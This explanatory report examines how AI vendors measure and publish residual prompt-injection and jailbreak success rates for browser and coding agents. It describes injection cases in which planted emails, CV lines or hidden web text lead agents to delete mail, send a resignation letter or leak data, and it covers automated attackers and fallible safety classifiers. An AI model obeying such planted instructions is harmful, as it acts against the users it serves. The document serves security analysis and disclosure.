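# Publishing Residual Attack Success Rates as Product Risk Disclosure

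## What a vendor discloses when it publishes an attack success rate

An attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts, or of test scenarios, in which an attacker gets an AI system to do what the attacker wants. Some AI companies measure this rate on their own products and publish it at launch. Readers usually care most about the rate with the product's protections switched on, since it shows how often attacks still succeeded in the company's own tests.

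On 26 August 2025, Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, announced a pilot of Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Claude see pages, click buttons and fill in forms in Google's Chrome browser. It is an agent, an AI system that takes actions on a user's behalf, such as browsing, sending email or running code. Anthropic offered the extension to 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan and opened a waiting list for others. *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, the post announcing the pilot, also reported an attack test of 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios, in which 23.6% of the attacks succeeded without the new protections and 11.2% succeeded with them.

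Anthropic called the drop to 11.2% a meaningful improvement over an older Claude feature that worked from the user's screen, but it wanted the percentages "much closer to zero" before a wider release. In the meantime, it advised users to start with sites they trusted, keep in mind what data Claude could see, and avoid using the extension on sites involving financial, legal, medical or other sensitive information. It also asked for testers whose own setups were not safety-critical.

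OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had published a figure of this kind seven months earlier for a browser agent called Operator. It appeared in the system card, the long technical document that a developer publishes with a model to report its safety tests. The *Operator System Card* (2025) reported that the agent was susceptible to attack in 23% of 31 scenarios, compared with 62% with no protections. Anthropic put its number in the launch announcement, where prospective users would be more likely to see it.

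### The attacks and the safeguards

The attack in both tests was prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in something the AI system reads. Anthropic's example was an email that imitated a message from the user's employer, asked the recipient to delete emails for "mailbox hygiene", and said no further confirmation was necessary. The user had only wanted Claude to process the inbox, but Claude took the message for an order and deleted the user's mail. With the new protections, Claude identified the same email as a likely phishing attempt and did not delete the mail.

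Injection is indirect when the instructions are in third-party content such as a web page or an email, and direct when they come through the chat. The inbox attack is indirect. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes another indirect case. A recruiter uses an AI system to score CVs, and a candidate who never accesses that system directly hides a line of text in a CV instructing it to approve the CV for interview.

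A jailbreak, by contrast, is a prompt, usually from the user, that gets a model to give help its rules forbid. People often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably, a habit that the software developer Simon Willison (2024) objected to. The confusion is understandable because the techniques overlap. For instance, an attacker can deliver a jailbreak by indirect injection, hiding it in a web page.

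Safeguards are the protections that a vendor adds around a model. Anthropic listed several for Claude for Chrome. Users could grant or withdraw access site by site, and Claude asked before high-risk actions such as purchases. Anthropic blocked some categories of website, including financial services, and rewrote the standing instructions that Claude receives before the user's own. It had also begun to test classifiers, programs that screen content for suspicious instructions. The residual rate is the attack success rate that remains with the vendor's safeguards on, and it was 11.2% for this launch.

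The meaning of a published attack success rate depends partly on which safeguards were on during testing. Anthropic ran all of its tests in an experimental "autonomous mode", in which Claude skips most requests for confirmation. Most pilot users presumably kept the default setting, which asks for more confirmations, and Anthropic gave no rate for that setting. The rate there may well have been lower, unless users clicked through the confirmations without reading them.

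The baseline is also a little unclear. The text of the post gives 23.6% as the rate for browser use without Anthropic's safety mitigations, but the chart's caption describes what seems to be the same result as the new product "with only previous safety mitigations". If the caption is right, the 23.6% was already a partly protected rate. The 11.2% rate also doesn't fit the number of test cases. Twenty-nine successes in 123 cases make 23.6%, but no whole number of successes makes 11.2% (13 would give 10.6% and 14 would give 11.4%). Perhaps the testers ran some cases more than once, but Anthropic did not explain the mismatch.

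In the same post, Anthropic also reports that the new safeguards cut the attack success rate from 35.7% to 0% on a "challenge" set of four browser-specific attack types, such as instructions hidden in invisible form fields or in a tab's title. The zero is less surprising than it looks, because Anthropic had built defences with these attack types in mind. Anthropic could have led with this result to flatter its product, but it led with the less favourable result from the larger test.

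It is also unclear what OpenAI's 23% includes, though it seems to describe the model alone. Operator also had a separate monitor that watched the screen and paused the agent when it detected a possible injection. In another test, this monitor missed only one of 77 attempts. OpenAI's staff reviewed the scenarios by hand, judged that only one truly concerning example remained, and reported that the monitor caught it. The residual rate of the whole product was therefore probably well below 23% under the strict definition.

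### Who gets hurt

OpenAI sorted Operator's risks by their source. A website might attack the user through the agent, the user might ask for something harmful, or the model might make a mistake. The distinction matters when interpreting a published rate because each kind of risk harms a different party.

In an indirect injection, a third party mounts the attack and the system's primary user is often the victim, according to the 2025 classification of attacks on AI by NIST, the US standards institute. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) demonstrates how this can happen during an ordinary request. OpenAI had trained an automated attacker to look for weaknesses in the agent inside Atlas, its browser. The attacker placed an email in a test user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the chief executive. When the user later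 asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the resignation letter on the user's behalf instead of writing the reply.

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and the risk falls mainly on other people. Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that universal jailbreaks, which work across many different requests, pose the greatest risk of enabling real-world harm. More recently, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a defender success rate, so the attack success rate against the model itself was 8.5%, though OpenAI runs further classifiers around the model that may stop some of those requests. An accountant who uses Astra for spreadsheets faces no more risk from these failures than someone who has never used it, since both are possible targets of cyberattacks.

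The two rates are therefore useful to different readers. An injection rate helps a user decide whether to give an agent access to a mailbox. A jailbreak rate is more useful to regulators and the public, who want to know what a determined person could get out of the model. Businesses that build on a model need both, because injected instructions can hijack their employees' agents and their customers can attack the system directly. NIST notes that the business can be the victim of a direct attack, since a user may extract a system's confidential instructions or manipulate the tools it controls to reach the company's own servers.

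The distinction is not absolute, but it holds often enough that merging the two rates, or quoting one as if it were the other, would mislead readers. As an exception, an email with injected instructions could cause an agent to forward it to everyone in the user's contacts, spreading the harm well beyond the first user.

Vendors do not always make it easy to tell jailbreak results from prompt injection results. The Operator system card reports that the agent scored 100% on three sets of ChatGPT jailbreaks, where higher is better, and 23% on prompt injection scenarios, where lower is better. A reader could mistake the first score for safety against all attacks, but it does not measure how the agent handles a malicious email.

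### Why some attacks still succeed

Well-built conventional software keeps the commands it runs separate from the data it handles. Where programmers neglect this, attackers get in. In SQL injection, a nearly thirty-year-old attack on websites, someone types a database command into a form field and the database runs it. Programmers can now reliably prevent this by passing the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database cannot treat the text as a command.

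Language models do not receive data and instructions through separate channels, so the user's request and the attacker's email arrive in one stream. NIST traces many of the weaknesses in applications built on these models to this lack of separation. According to David C, there is no data or instruction inside the model, only the "next token", which is the fragment of text the model predicts at each step.

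Developers label the parts of that stream, marking one passage as the user's and another as the contents of a web page, and they train models to give the user's text more authority. But *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models judge where a passage came from largely by how it sounds. This weakness has outlasted several generations of models. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) could still fool every leading model they tested about who had written what, even though the right answer is in principle easy to work out.

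Safeguards around the model help, but many of them are also machine-learning models. An attacker may fool them too, and NIST warns that they may fail on the same inputs as the model they monitor.

On 8 December 2025 David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, wrote that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" the way SQL injection can be, and that it will remain a residual risk that no product can remove. On 22 December OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

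Neither statement is a proof. David C argues from how current models work and hedges accordingly, and a different design could change the conclusion. OpenAI sells agents, so it stands to gain if customers see the remaining failures as unavoidable. However, the NCSC has no such product and reached much the same view. The attack success rate can fall, and Anthropic has since reported less than 0.08% for a later configuration in its internal testing. But that testing combines attack techniques already known to work, so it cannot rule out a new one.

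If the two statements are right, publishing a residual rate differs from disclosing an ordinary software flaw, which the vendor can usually patch. The vendor is reporting a flaw that it can reduce but does not expect to eliminate, and it releases the product anyway. David C accepts the implication that systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk should not use a language model. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) puts more weight on building agents so that a manipulated one can do only limited harm.

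### What the figure leaves open

Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that it would keep publishing its progress, partly "to help customers make informed deployment decisions". But the 11.2% was a share of attacks, not of browsing sessions, so customers can't tell from it how often they will meet an attack. Safeguards that stop nearly nine attacks in ten may sound reassuring, yet Willison (2025), in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, a blog post written on launch day, called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate". A vendor can also disclose the risk without a number. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a standard "Elevated Risk" label for certain features, and it is not obvious that a user learns less from the label than from a percentage.

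A buyer choosing between two agents may not be able to compare their published attack success rates. Claude for Chrome's 11.2% is about half of Operator's 23%, but the rates come from different tests. OpenAI compiled its 31 scenarios from situations in which older versions of its model had failed at some point, while Anthropic used 123 cases of its own. The two companies may also have counted different things as a successful attack.

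The hardest question is whether publishing an attack success rate shifts any of the blame for a successful attack, in court or in public opinion, from the company to the user. Anthropic told its pilot users that some attacks still got through, and told them which sites to avoid. Suppose one of them opens a medical portal with the extension running, and an instruction planted on the page sends the records to a stranger. The user had been warned, and Anthropic had built the agent, measured how often it failed and decided to release it.

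## How the number is produced

To measure an attack success rate, a vendor writes test scenarios, picks an attacker, decides how many tries the attacker gets, chooses which safeguards are on, defines what counts as a success, and calculates the share of attacks that succeed. Each choice affects the result, sometimes enormously. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) scored the same attack at 96.0% with one grader and 2.7% with another.

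A browser test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, illustrates these steps. Anthropic ran several of its models through 129 scenarios in Claude Cowork, one of its agent products, and allowed the attacker ten attempts per scenario, or 1,290 attempts per model and setting. It reported the results as shares of both attempts and scenarios, with and without safeguards, so a reader can check much of the arithmetic.

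### Choosing the scenarios

A scenario consists of a task from the user, the material the agent will read while doing it, a place in that material where the attacker can write, and an outcome the attacker wants. In an example Anthropic gave in November 2025, the user asks the agent to reply to meeting requests, and one email contains instructions in white text. The attack succeeds if the agent forwards confidential mail to an outside address.

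The final percentage is an average over the test scenarios. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack success rate as an estimate, much like the survival rate in a drug trial. The test scenarios represent a wider set of attacks, just as the trial's patients represent a wider population. But testers often do not define that wider set, which makes it hard to say what the rate estimates.

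Poorly chosen scenarios can also produce "successes" that harm nobody. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 supposedly harmful prompts from a published jailbreak study and found a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy. Counting answers to the other nine as successful attacks makes a model look less safe than it is.

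The average also gives every scenario the same weight, so a successful attack that makes a bank transfer counts the same as one that does little harm. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reported in August 2026 that 0.3% of attacks succeeded against its Fable 5 model with safeguards on. It added that all of the successes were in low-severity scenarios, which the percentage alone does not show.

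The fewer scenarios a test has, the more each one changes the share broken. Anthropic's computer-use test, in which the agent operates a desktop through its graphical interface, has 14 test cases, so one more broken case adds about seven percentage points. The browser test has 129 environments, so one more adds less than one point. Anthropic kept these environments out of training. If it had trained Opus 5 on them, the model could have learned those particular traps without becoming safer on the open web.

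### Choosing the attacker

The easiest way to simulate an attacker is to replay a fixed list of known attacks against each new model. The IPI benchmark, which the security firm Gray Swan built with several partners, works this way. Anthropic points out that a model may resist established attack patterns and still fall to a new one. Fixed lists also become less useful over time. Anthropic stopped reporting an earlier Gray Swan benchmark because its models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases.

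An adaptive attacker changes its attack in response to what the system does. For its coding and computer-use tests, Anthropic uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves through search and trial and error, with some human guidance. In the coding test, Shade had learned from an earlier set of models before Anthropic used it on the new ones. In the computer-use test, it optimised directly against the test cases. An attacker that has learned only from older models may miss weaknesses that are new in the latest one, so the coding result could somewhat understate the risk.

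A stronger attacker can sharply raise the measured attack success rate. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 0% rate on an earlier version of the computer-use test when it used extended thinking, a mode in which it reasons at length before acting. Anthropic then worked with Gray Swan on a stronger attacker, which succeeded against the same model on 28.0% of single attempts.

Vendors can also pay people, called red-teamers, to attack the system. Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that human security researchers consistently beat automated systems at finding creative attacks, and professional red-teamers supplied the attacks for the July browser test. It is not entirely clear how far those attacks were adapted to each model, because Anthropic calls the test adaptive but also describes the attacks as part of the 129 environments. If the red-teamers wrote one set of attacks and Anthropic reused it, models similar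 to the ones they practised on would look worse than the rest.

Anthropic describes its adaptive tests as deliberately permissive. The attacker can work directly on the test scenarios and try many times, while a real attacker usually does not know how the target is set up and risks detection with every attempt. This is a fair reason to think the rates overstate the danger from an ordinary attacker, but it offers little reassurance about an attacker with a better technique than the testers had.

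### Setting the number of attempts

A language model's output is partly random, so an attack that fails once may work on the next try. An attacker who makes more attempts is therefore more likely to succeed, even if they learn nothing in between.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison of two jailbreak methods with success rates of 89% and 31%. The method that scored 89% sampled 392 responses to each prompt, while the other sampled one. If each response has a 1% chance of breaking the rules, the chance that at least one of 392 does is about 98%. The gap between the methods might have come largely from the number of tries.

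One remedy is to report more than one success rate. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injection on web pages, gives one rate for the first attempt and another for cases in which at least one attempt succeeded. The difference indicates how much an attacker gains by revising the attack and trying again.

### Fixing the configuration

Testers can evaluate the same model alone, with a layer that screens incoming content, or with both that layer and one that blocks actions. Anthropic calls its screening classifiers "probes". Its "auto mode" adds a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions just before Claude takes them, so an attack has to get past both layers.

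The July browser results cover Claude with no safeguards and Claude with auto mode. But Anthropic says Claude Cowork never runs without safeguards, because the probes are on even for people who don't use auto mode. The higher figure therefore applies to no Cowork customer, and the lower one only to those who use auto mode, the safest setting. The table has no figure for customers with probes alone, whose rate falls somewhere between the two.

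The difference may be large, since probes alone gave mixed results in other tests. With thinking on, they cut Opus 5's attempt-level rate from 0.56% to 0.18% in the coding test and from 0.54% to 0.25% in the computer-use test. Without thinking, the computer-use rate rose from 0.39% to 0.43%, which Anthropic attributed to noise.

The configuration also includes whether thinking is on, and the effect of thinking is hard to predict. In the browser test without safeguards, thinking raised the attempt-level rate against Claude Opus 4.8 from 17.8% to 31.5%. In the computer-use test, it lowered the rate against Claude Sonnet 5 from 6.04% to 2.25%. A vendor that publishes results for only one mode can make a model look considerably better or worse.

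Stricter safeguards usually lower the rate, but they also interrupt legitimate work. A classifier that blocked every web page would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless. In February 2026, Anthropic compared two generations of safeguards on Claude Opus 4.6 over 389 browser scenarios. The attacker succeeded in one scenario (0.26%) with the old safeguards and three (0.77%) with the new ones. Anthropic chose the new safeguards anyway, because they produced 15 times fewer false alarms in real traffic. That seems a sensible trade, but a reader who saw only the attack success rates would think the safeguards had become worse.

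### Judging success

In the browser test, a program determines whether each attack worked by checking the state of the environment afterwards, for instance whether an email has gone to the attacker's address. The check is consistent and hard to fool, but it only detects the outcome its programmers had in mind. If an agent obeyed the attacker but mistyped the address, the program might record the attack as a failure.

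Some outcomes leave no clear trace for a program to find. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of injection detectors, used programs to check attacks that had a reliable signal, such as a reply in the wrong language after an injected instruction to translate. For the remaining attacks, it used a second language model to judge the outcome by answering a strict yes-or-no question.

The study also ran the same documents without any injection and subtracted the result, because a model sometimes does what the attacker wants by coincidence. *LongPIBench* (2026) included a similar control. In a paper-review task, the model met the attacker's goal in 3% of cases with no attack present, so an uncorrected rate of 3% on that task would not have shown that the attack had any effect.

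The 96.0% and 2.7% from Nguyen and colleagues show how badly a crude grader can overstate an attack's success. The attack translated harmful requests into less widely spoken languages. The grader behind the 96.0% searched the answers for refusal phrases and counted an attack as successful if it found none. The grader behind the 2.7% was a language model that also considered whether the answer was specific and convincing. When the researchers read 50 of the final answers from one of the three models they tested, they found that 31 merely translated the request back into English, neither refusing it nor helping an attacker.

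Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of grader error. Let a be the true attack success rate, t the share of real successes that the grader recognises, and f the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the measured rate is then

t × a + f × (1 − a).

In one example, two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the grader is right 80% of the time on each. The grader still reports 60% for one and 46% for the other, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems.

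The formula matters even more at the low rates that vendors now publish. Suppose the true rate is 1% and the grader recognises every real success, but also counts 2% of the failures as successes. The measured rate is then about 3%, and about two-thirds of the reported successes are actually failures.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that repeated attempts increase the effect of grading errors, because a single false positive is enough to mark a scenario as broken. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of failed attempts at random, nearly 10% of secure scenarios will appear broken after ten attempts, and about 87% after 200. They also sent an older open model 50 harmful requests 100 times each, without a jailbreak. A phrase-matching grader gave a success rate of 100%, while a language-model grader gave 50%.

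A vendor's published rate can change when its grading method does. Anthropic noted in August 2026 that the grader behind its November 2025 browser results was no longer available. The company had moved to a more capable grading system and a manual review of the successful attacks, which together produced fewer false positives. The new method is probably better, but some of the fall in the rate since November could come from the grading instead of the product. The manual review can only lower the rate, because it doesn't cover attacks that the grader marked as failures.

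### Dividing by attempts or by scenarios

An attempt-level rate is the share of all attempts that succeed, and a scenario-level rate is the share of scenarios broken at least once. These are Anthropic's July browser results for four models with thinking on:

| Model | Attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios, no safeguards | Attempts, auto mode | Scenarios, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 (63%) | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
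| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 (55%) | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 (9%) | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 (7%) | 0% | 0 of 129 |

In one test of Opus 4.8 without safeguards, attackers succeeded on fewer than a third of their attempts but at least once in nearly two-thirds of the scenarios. The attempt-level rate is closer to the risk for a user who comes across a single malicious page, and the scenario-level rate is closer to the risk for a company whose attacker keeps trying. When every scenario gets the same number of attempts, the scenario-level rate is always at least as high as the attempt-level rate, so a vendor that wanted to report a small number would quote the latter.

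The two rates can rank systems differently. Against Sonnet 5, 0.93% of attempts succeeded with thinking and 1.01% without it, so thinking looks slightly safer. But attacks broke nine scenarios with thinking and seven without, so thinking looks slightly worse by that measure. The underlying counts are about 12 and 13 successful attempts, a difference too small to support a conclusion.

Together, the rates also indicate where an improvement came from. In scenarios where at least one attempt succeeded, on average about five in ten attempts worked against Opus 4.8 and a little over four in ten against Opus 5. Opus 5 did better mainly because there were far more scenarios in which every attempt failed.

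### Attacks the model never meets

The attack success rate depends on whether the denominator includes every attack planted or only those the agent encountered. These counts can differ because an agent on the web chooses its own route and may never open the page or scroll to the paragraph that contains the attacker's instruction. If testers plant 100 attacks, and the agent reads 80 of them and obeys eight, the rate is 8% of the attacks planted and 10% of those encountered.

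In its February 2026 browser test, Anthropic counted only the attacks that the agent encountered, because models of different ability navigate differently. This measures resistance better, since an agent that navigates too poorly to reach an attack has not resisted it. But it reflects the risk to users less well, because a user is just as safe when the agent misses an attack by luck as when it resists one.

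Anthropic took the same approach in August, reporting rates for "attacks that reached the model" and explaining in a footnote that some never do. Fewer attacks reached the older Opus 4.5 because of how it behaved, but those that did had the highest success rate, at 17.6% before additional safeguards. Opus 5's rate was 3.8%. If Anthropic had divided by all the attacks it planted, Opus 4.5's rate would have been lower.

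For the July test, Anthropic instead selected environments in which the model always views the attack, which should remove the problem. A few attempts may still have been dropped from the count, because no whole number of successes out of 1,290 gives Opus 5's 3.70% (47 would be 3.64% and 48 would be 3.72%). Dropped attempts could also explain the odd 11.2% from the 2025 pilot, since 13 successes among 116 encountered attacks would round to that figure, but this is only a guess.

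Testers must also decide what to do with runs that crash or produce garbled output. *BrowseSafe++* mostly excludes failed, refused and malformed responses from its scores for detecting injections. In an attack test, excluding such runs gives a higher attack success rate than counting them as successful resistance, because the denominator shrinks while the number of successful attacks stays the same.

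### Why repeated attempts do not follow the simple formula

A reader who knows the chance that one attempt succeeds might hope to work out the chance over many. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 1%, the chance of at least one success rises to about 60% by the 90th attempt. This is correct if p is the same for every attempt and the attempts do not influence each other, but neither condition holds in most published tests.

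Anthropic's February results for Opus 4.6 show how far off the formula can be. In the computer-use test, with extended thinking and no additional safeguards, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time at one attempt. From that rate, the formula gives about an 86% chance of success by the tenth attempt and near certainty long before the 200th, but the measured rate at 200 attempts was 78.6%. With the safeguards on, the measured rate was 9.7% at one attempt and 57.1% at 200, where the formula again gives near certainty.

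This is because some scenarios are harder to attack than others. The 78.6% matches 11 of the 14 test cases in Anthropic's computer-use test, so all 200 attempts apparently failed in three cases, while attacks succeeded easily in others. The 17.8% average does not show this variation.

In a simpler test, half the scenarios might be impossible to break, while each attack on the other half succeeds 40% of the time. The success rate could never pass 50%, because repeated attempts on the impossible half would still fail. But the average for a single attempt is 20%, and the formula converts this to 89% after ten attempts. In general, for a given average, the more the scenarios differ in how easily they are broken, the lower the success rate after repeated independent attempts.

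The July browser results follow this pattern. The formula predicts about 126 broken scenarios after ten attempts for Opus 4.8, based on its 31.5% rate, but attackers broke 81. For Opus 5 it predicts about 40, and they broke 11. Opus 5's computer-use result is more extreme. About 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded without safeguards, all in the same test case, whereas the formula predicts successes in nine of the 14 test cases.

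The formula could also give too low a figure, because an attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the 50th attempt than on the first. In the Opus 4.6 test, the attacker refined its attacks over the 200 attempts, but the differences between scenarios evidently had a larger effect than whatever it learned.

Two systems with the same attack success rate on one attempt can have different rates over many attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues demonstrated this by changing how randomly a model picks its words. The average chance of success on one attempt stayed at about 20% at most settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 attempts rose as the randomness increased. This happened because many prompts that had almost never worked now had a small chance of working on each attempt, which made them more likely to work at least once in 49 attempts.

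*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) extrapolates better by giving each harmful request its own probability of success. It assumes that these probabilities follow a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, α and β. The tester estimates α and β from a few attempts per request. The expected attack success rate after N attempts is then 1 − B(α, β + N) / B(α, β), where B is the beta function.

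A curve of this kind through the two Opus 4.6 figures, 17.8% and 78.6%, gives a rate of about 50% at ten attempts, compared with 86% from the simple formula. This is a rough illustration, since it rests on two points from 14 test cases and ignores the attacker's learning. But it suggests that a buyer who applied the simple formula to the one-attempt rate could greatly overestimate the rate at ten attempts.

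### What a zero means

With auto mode on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in the browser test. The Decoder reported this result in *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which called prompt injection the biggest security flaw in AI agents. However, a finite test cannot show that the true success rate is zero.

When none of n independent attack attempts succeeds, the rule of three gives an approximate upper limit on the true success rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)^n. The limit is the highest p for which that chance is still 5%, found by setting the expression equal to 5% and solving for p. For large n, it is close to 3/n.

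The limit is about 0.23% when calculated from 1,290 attempts and about 2.3% when calculated from 129 scenarios. The smaller figure treats the ten attempts on each scenario as independent evidence. The results without safeguards indicate that they are not independent, since successes cluster heavily in a few scenarios. If an attack has already failed nine times against the same page and the same defences, a tenth failure adds little evidence. The safer statement is that, with 95% confidence, attackers would break no more than about 2.3% of scenarios like these within ten attempts.

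For the same reason, small differences near zero mean little. With auto mode on, one attempt against Opus 4.8 succeeded, which breaks one scenario. The corresponding limit for one scenario in 129 is about 3.6%, so the test cannot reliably distinguish Opus 4.8 from Opus 5 when both use auto mode. The results do show that auto mode greatly reduced successful attacks on Opus 4.8, from about 400 of 1,290 attempts to one.

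A related result also suggests that the true rate for Opus 5 might not be exactly zero. On what appears to be the same set of attacks, Anthropic found that 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5 with both the probes and the action classifier running. The classifiers evidently didn't stop every attack, and the zero for Opus 5 depended partly on the model itself.

Both limits are valid only if the scenarios are a random sample of the attacks that matter. But Anthropic curated its 129 environments, and attackers look for whatever works and then use it repeatedly. If an attacker finds a technique that none of the environments contains, neither 0.23% nor 2.3% is an upper limit on how often it will succeed.

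## What each vendor publishes and where a user would find it

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures for how well their agents resist attack, but in different places and forms. Anthropic gives consumers one attack success rate on a help page, *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, and publishes many more in its system cards. OpenAI's main figures are in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which mostly reports the defender success rate, the share of attacks that fail. The card also has an appendix on dots, OpenAI's always-on agents.

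These are the main prompt injection figures for the two companies' recent products, and what is known about five other vendors. A "surface" is the kind of environment an agent works in, such as a browser or a coding tool.

| Vendor and product | Published result | Test set-up | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude in Chrome with Opus 4.8 | Less than 0.08% of attacks succeed | "Current configuration", test size not given | Help page |
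| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% to 12.80% of attempts succeed, depending on the surface and the attacker | Safeguards on | System card |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% of indirect and about 0.05% of direct attacks succeed | OpenAI's automated attacker | System card, added in August 2026 |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | 99.79% of indirect and 99.99% of direct attacks fail | OpenAI's automated attacker | System card |
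| OpenAI, dots | No successes in 16,600 attack emails sent in bulk, or in 2,638 attempts with refined emails | OpenAI's automated attacker | Appendix to the GPT-6 Astra card |
| Google, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% chance of a success within 15 attempts | Public version, safeguards unknown | Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 |
| Microsoft, Meta, Perplexity and xAI | Not established | | |

The last row marks a gap in knowledge. It does not mean that these four companies publish nothing.

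### One user's path to a number

Anthropic's help page for Claude in Chrome starts with prompt injection, which Anthropic calls the biggest risk for AI tools that use a browser. In its example, invisible text in an ordinary to-do list tells Claude to fetch the user's bank statements and share them in the document. Before giving any figure, Anthropic warns that "the risk is not zero", because attackers may come up with methods that its tests did not cover.

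Further down, after a list of seven protections, Anthropic praises the robustness of Opus 4.8 and reports an attack success rate of less than 0.08% for its current configuration against attacks that combine techniques known to work. It immediately adds that the chance of an attack is still not zero.

Anthropic does not say how many attacks it ran, when it ran them, or whether the rate counts attempts or scenarios. The rate may come from the July browser test, in which one of 1,290 attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded with auto mode on, or 0.078%, just under the published limit. But professional red-teamers supplied those attacks, and the wording on the help page is closer to that of a November 2025 test, in which Anthropic used an automated attacker that "tries and combines many different prompt injection techniques".

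The help page's figure may also be the wrong one for a subscriber who uses a Fable model. In August, Anthropic reported a 0.3% attack success rate for Claude in Chrome with Fable 5, nearly four times as high, though possibly on a different test. The help page does not include this result.

Anthropic's advice is probably more useful to her than the percentage. Anthropic repeats the pilot's warning against financial, legal and medical uses, which means she should pay the bills herself whatever the attack success rate. It also warns against use with work accounts that hold sensitive company data and on sites that contain other people's personal information. For everything else, it suggests simple tasks and a separate browser profile with no access to bank, health or government accounts.

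But the product may not stop her. Anthropic blocked financial sites in the 2025 pilot. Claude now asks for permission before opening one, so she could approve a use that Anthropic advises against. The page names only adult content and pirated material as blocked categories.

Her default settings have changed too. When the extension's side panel runs as a Claude Cowork session, it starts in "Automatically approve" mode, in which Claude screens its own actions and stops only when something seems to need her decision. This default is closer to the autonomous mode that had an 11.2% attack success rate in the pilot, though with stronger safeguards. She can switch to approving every action herself.

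It is unclear whether the app shows any attack success rate before a user turns the feature on. If it doesn't, only people who look for safety information and read well into the page will see the 0.08% figure. A clause near the end of the page also makes users responsible for whatever Claude does in the browser on their behalf.

### Anthropic's rates by surface

To find out how Anthropic tests its browser agents, the subscriber would have to open a system card. In the card for Fable 5.1, which Anthropic published on 1 September 2026, the browser results start on page 88 of more than 200. They are much more detailed than the help page, and they sit beside separate results for coding and for computer use:

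| Surface and attacker | Attempts, no safeguards | Attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios broken, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, existing Shade attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Computer use, Shade attacker | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browser, red-teamers' attacks | 2.64% | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The coding and computer-use tests used the probes as safeguards, and the browser test used auto mode. Shade had 200 attempts at each scenario, and the browser attacks had ten.

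Fable 5.1 with safeguards looked nearly immune in the browser test, but the stronger coding attacker broke 90% of its scenarios. A programmer who lets the agent read unfamiliar code therefore needs a different figure from someone who uses it to fill in web forms, and a single average for the whole model would help neither.

The table does not prove that browsing is safer than coding, though. Gray Swan trained the stronger coding attacker on the same 40 scenarios that it then attacked. For browsing, Anthropic tested the newer models with attacks reused from tests against an older model, Opus 4.7. Anthropic considers the stronger coding attacker far more powerful than a realistic one, but plans to make it the main coding test. Its next card could show a much higher headline rate for coding than earlier cards, even if the product is no less safe.

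Results published under one model's name can also mislead, because another model may have produced some of the responses. Fable 5.1 has classifiers that screen for dangerous cybersecurity and biology requests, and when one of them blocks a request, an older model answers instead. In the test with the stronger coding attacker, about 64% of requests went to the older model, Opus 4.8. Every successful attack occurred when Opus 4.8 answered, and none occurred in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

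The 56.87% is thus largely a result for Opus 4.8. Anthropic was right to include the older model's responses, because its customers get them too. The zero for Fable 5.1 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model answered only the requests that a classifier let through, and the attacks it didn't receive may have been more dangerous. Still, the classifier that keeps people from misusing Fable 5.1 for hacking seems to have increased another risk by passing requests to a model that attackers could hijack more easily. Anthropic writes that it is working on how its classifiers interact.

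The September card also corrects some July results. Gray Swan found that runs labelled "without thinking" had used thinking on Anthropic's newest models. For Opus 5 in the computer-use test, without thinking or probes, the July card gave a rate of 0.39%, while the September card gives 3.57%, about nine times as high. Someone who relied on the July card would underestimate the risk in that setting and would see no warning in the card unless Anthropic had amended it.

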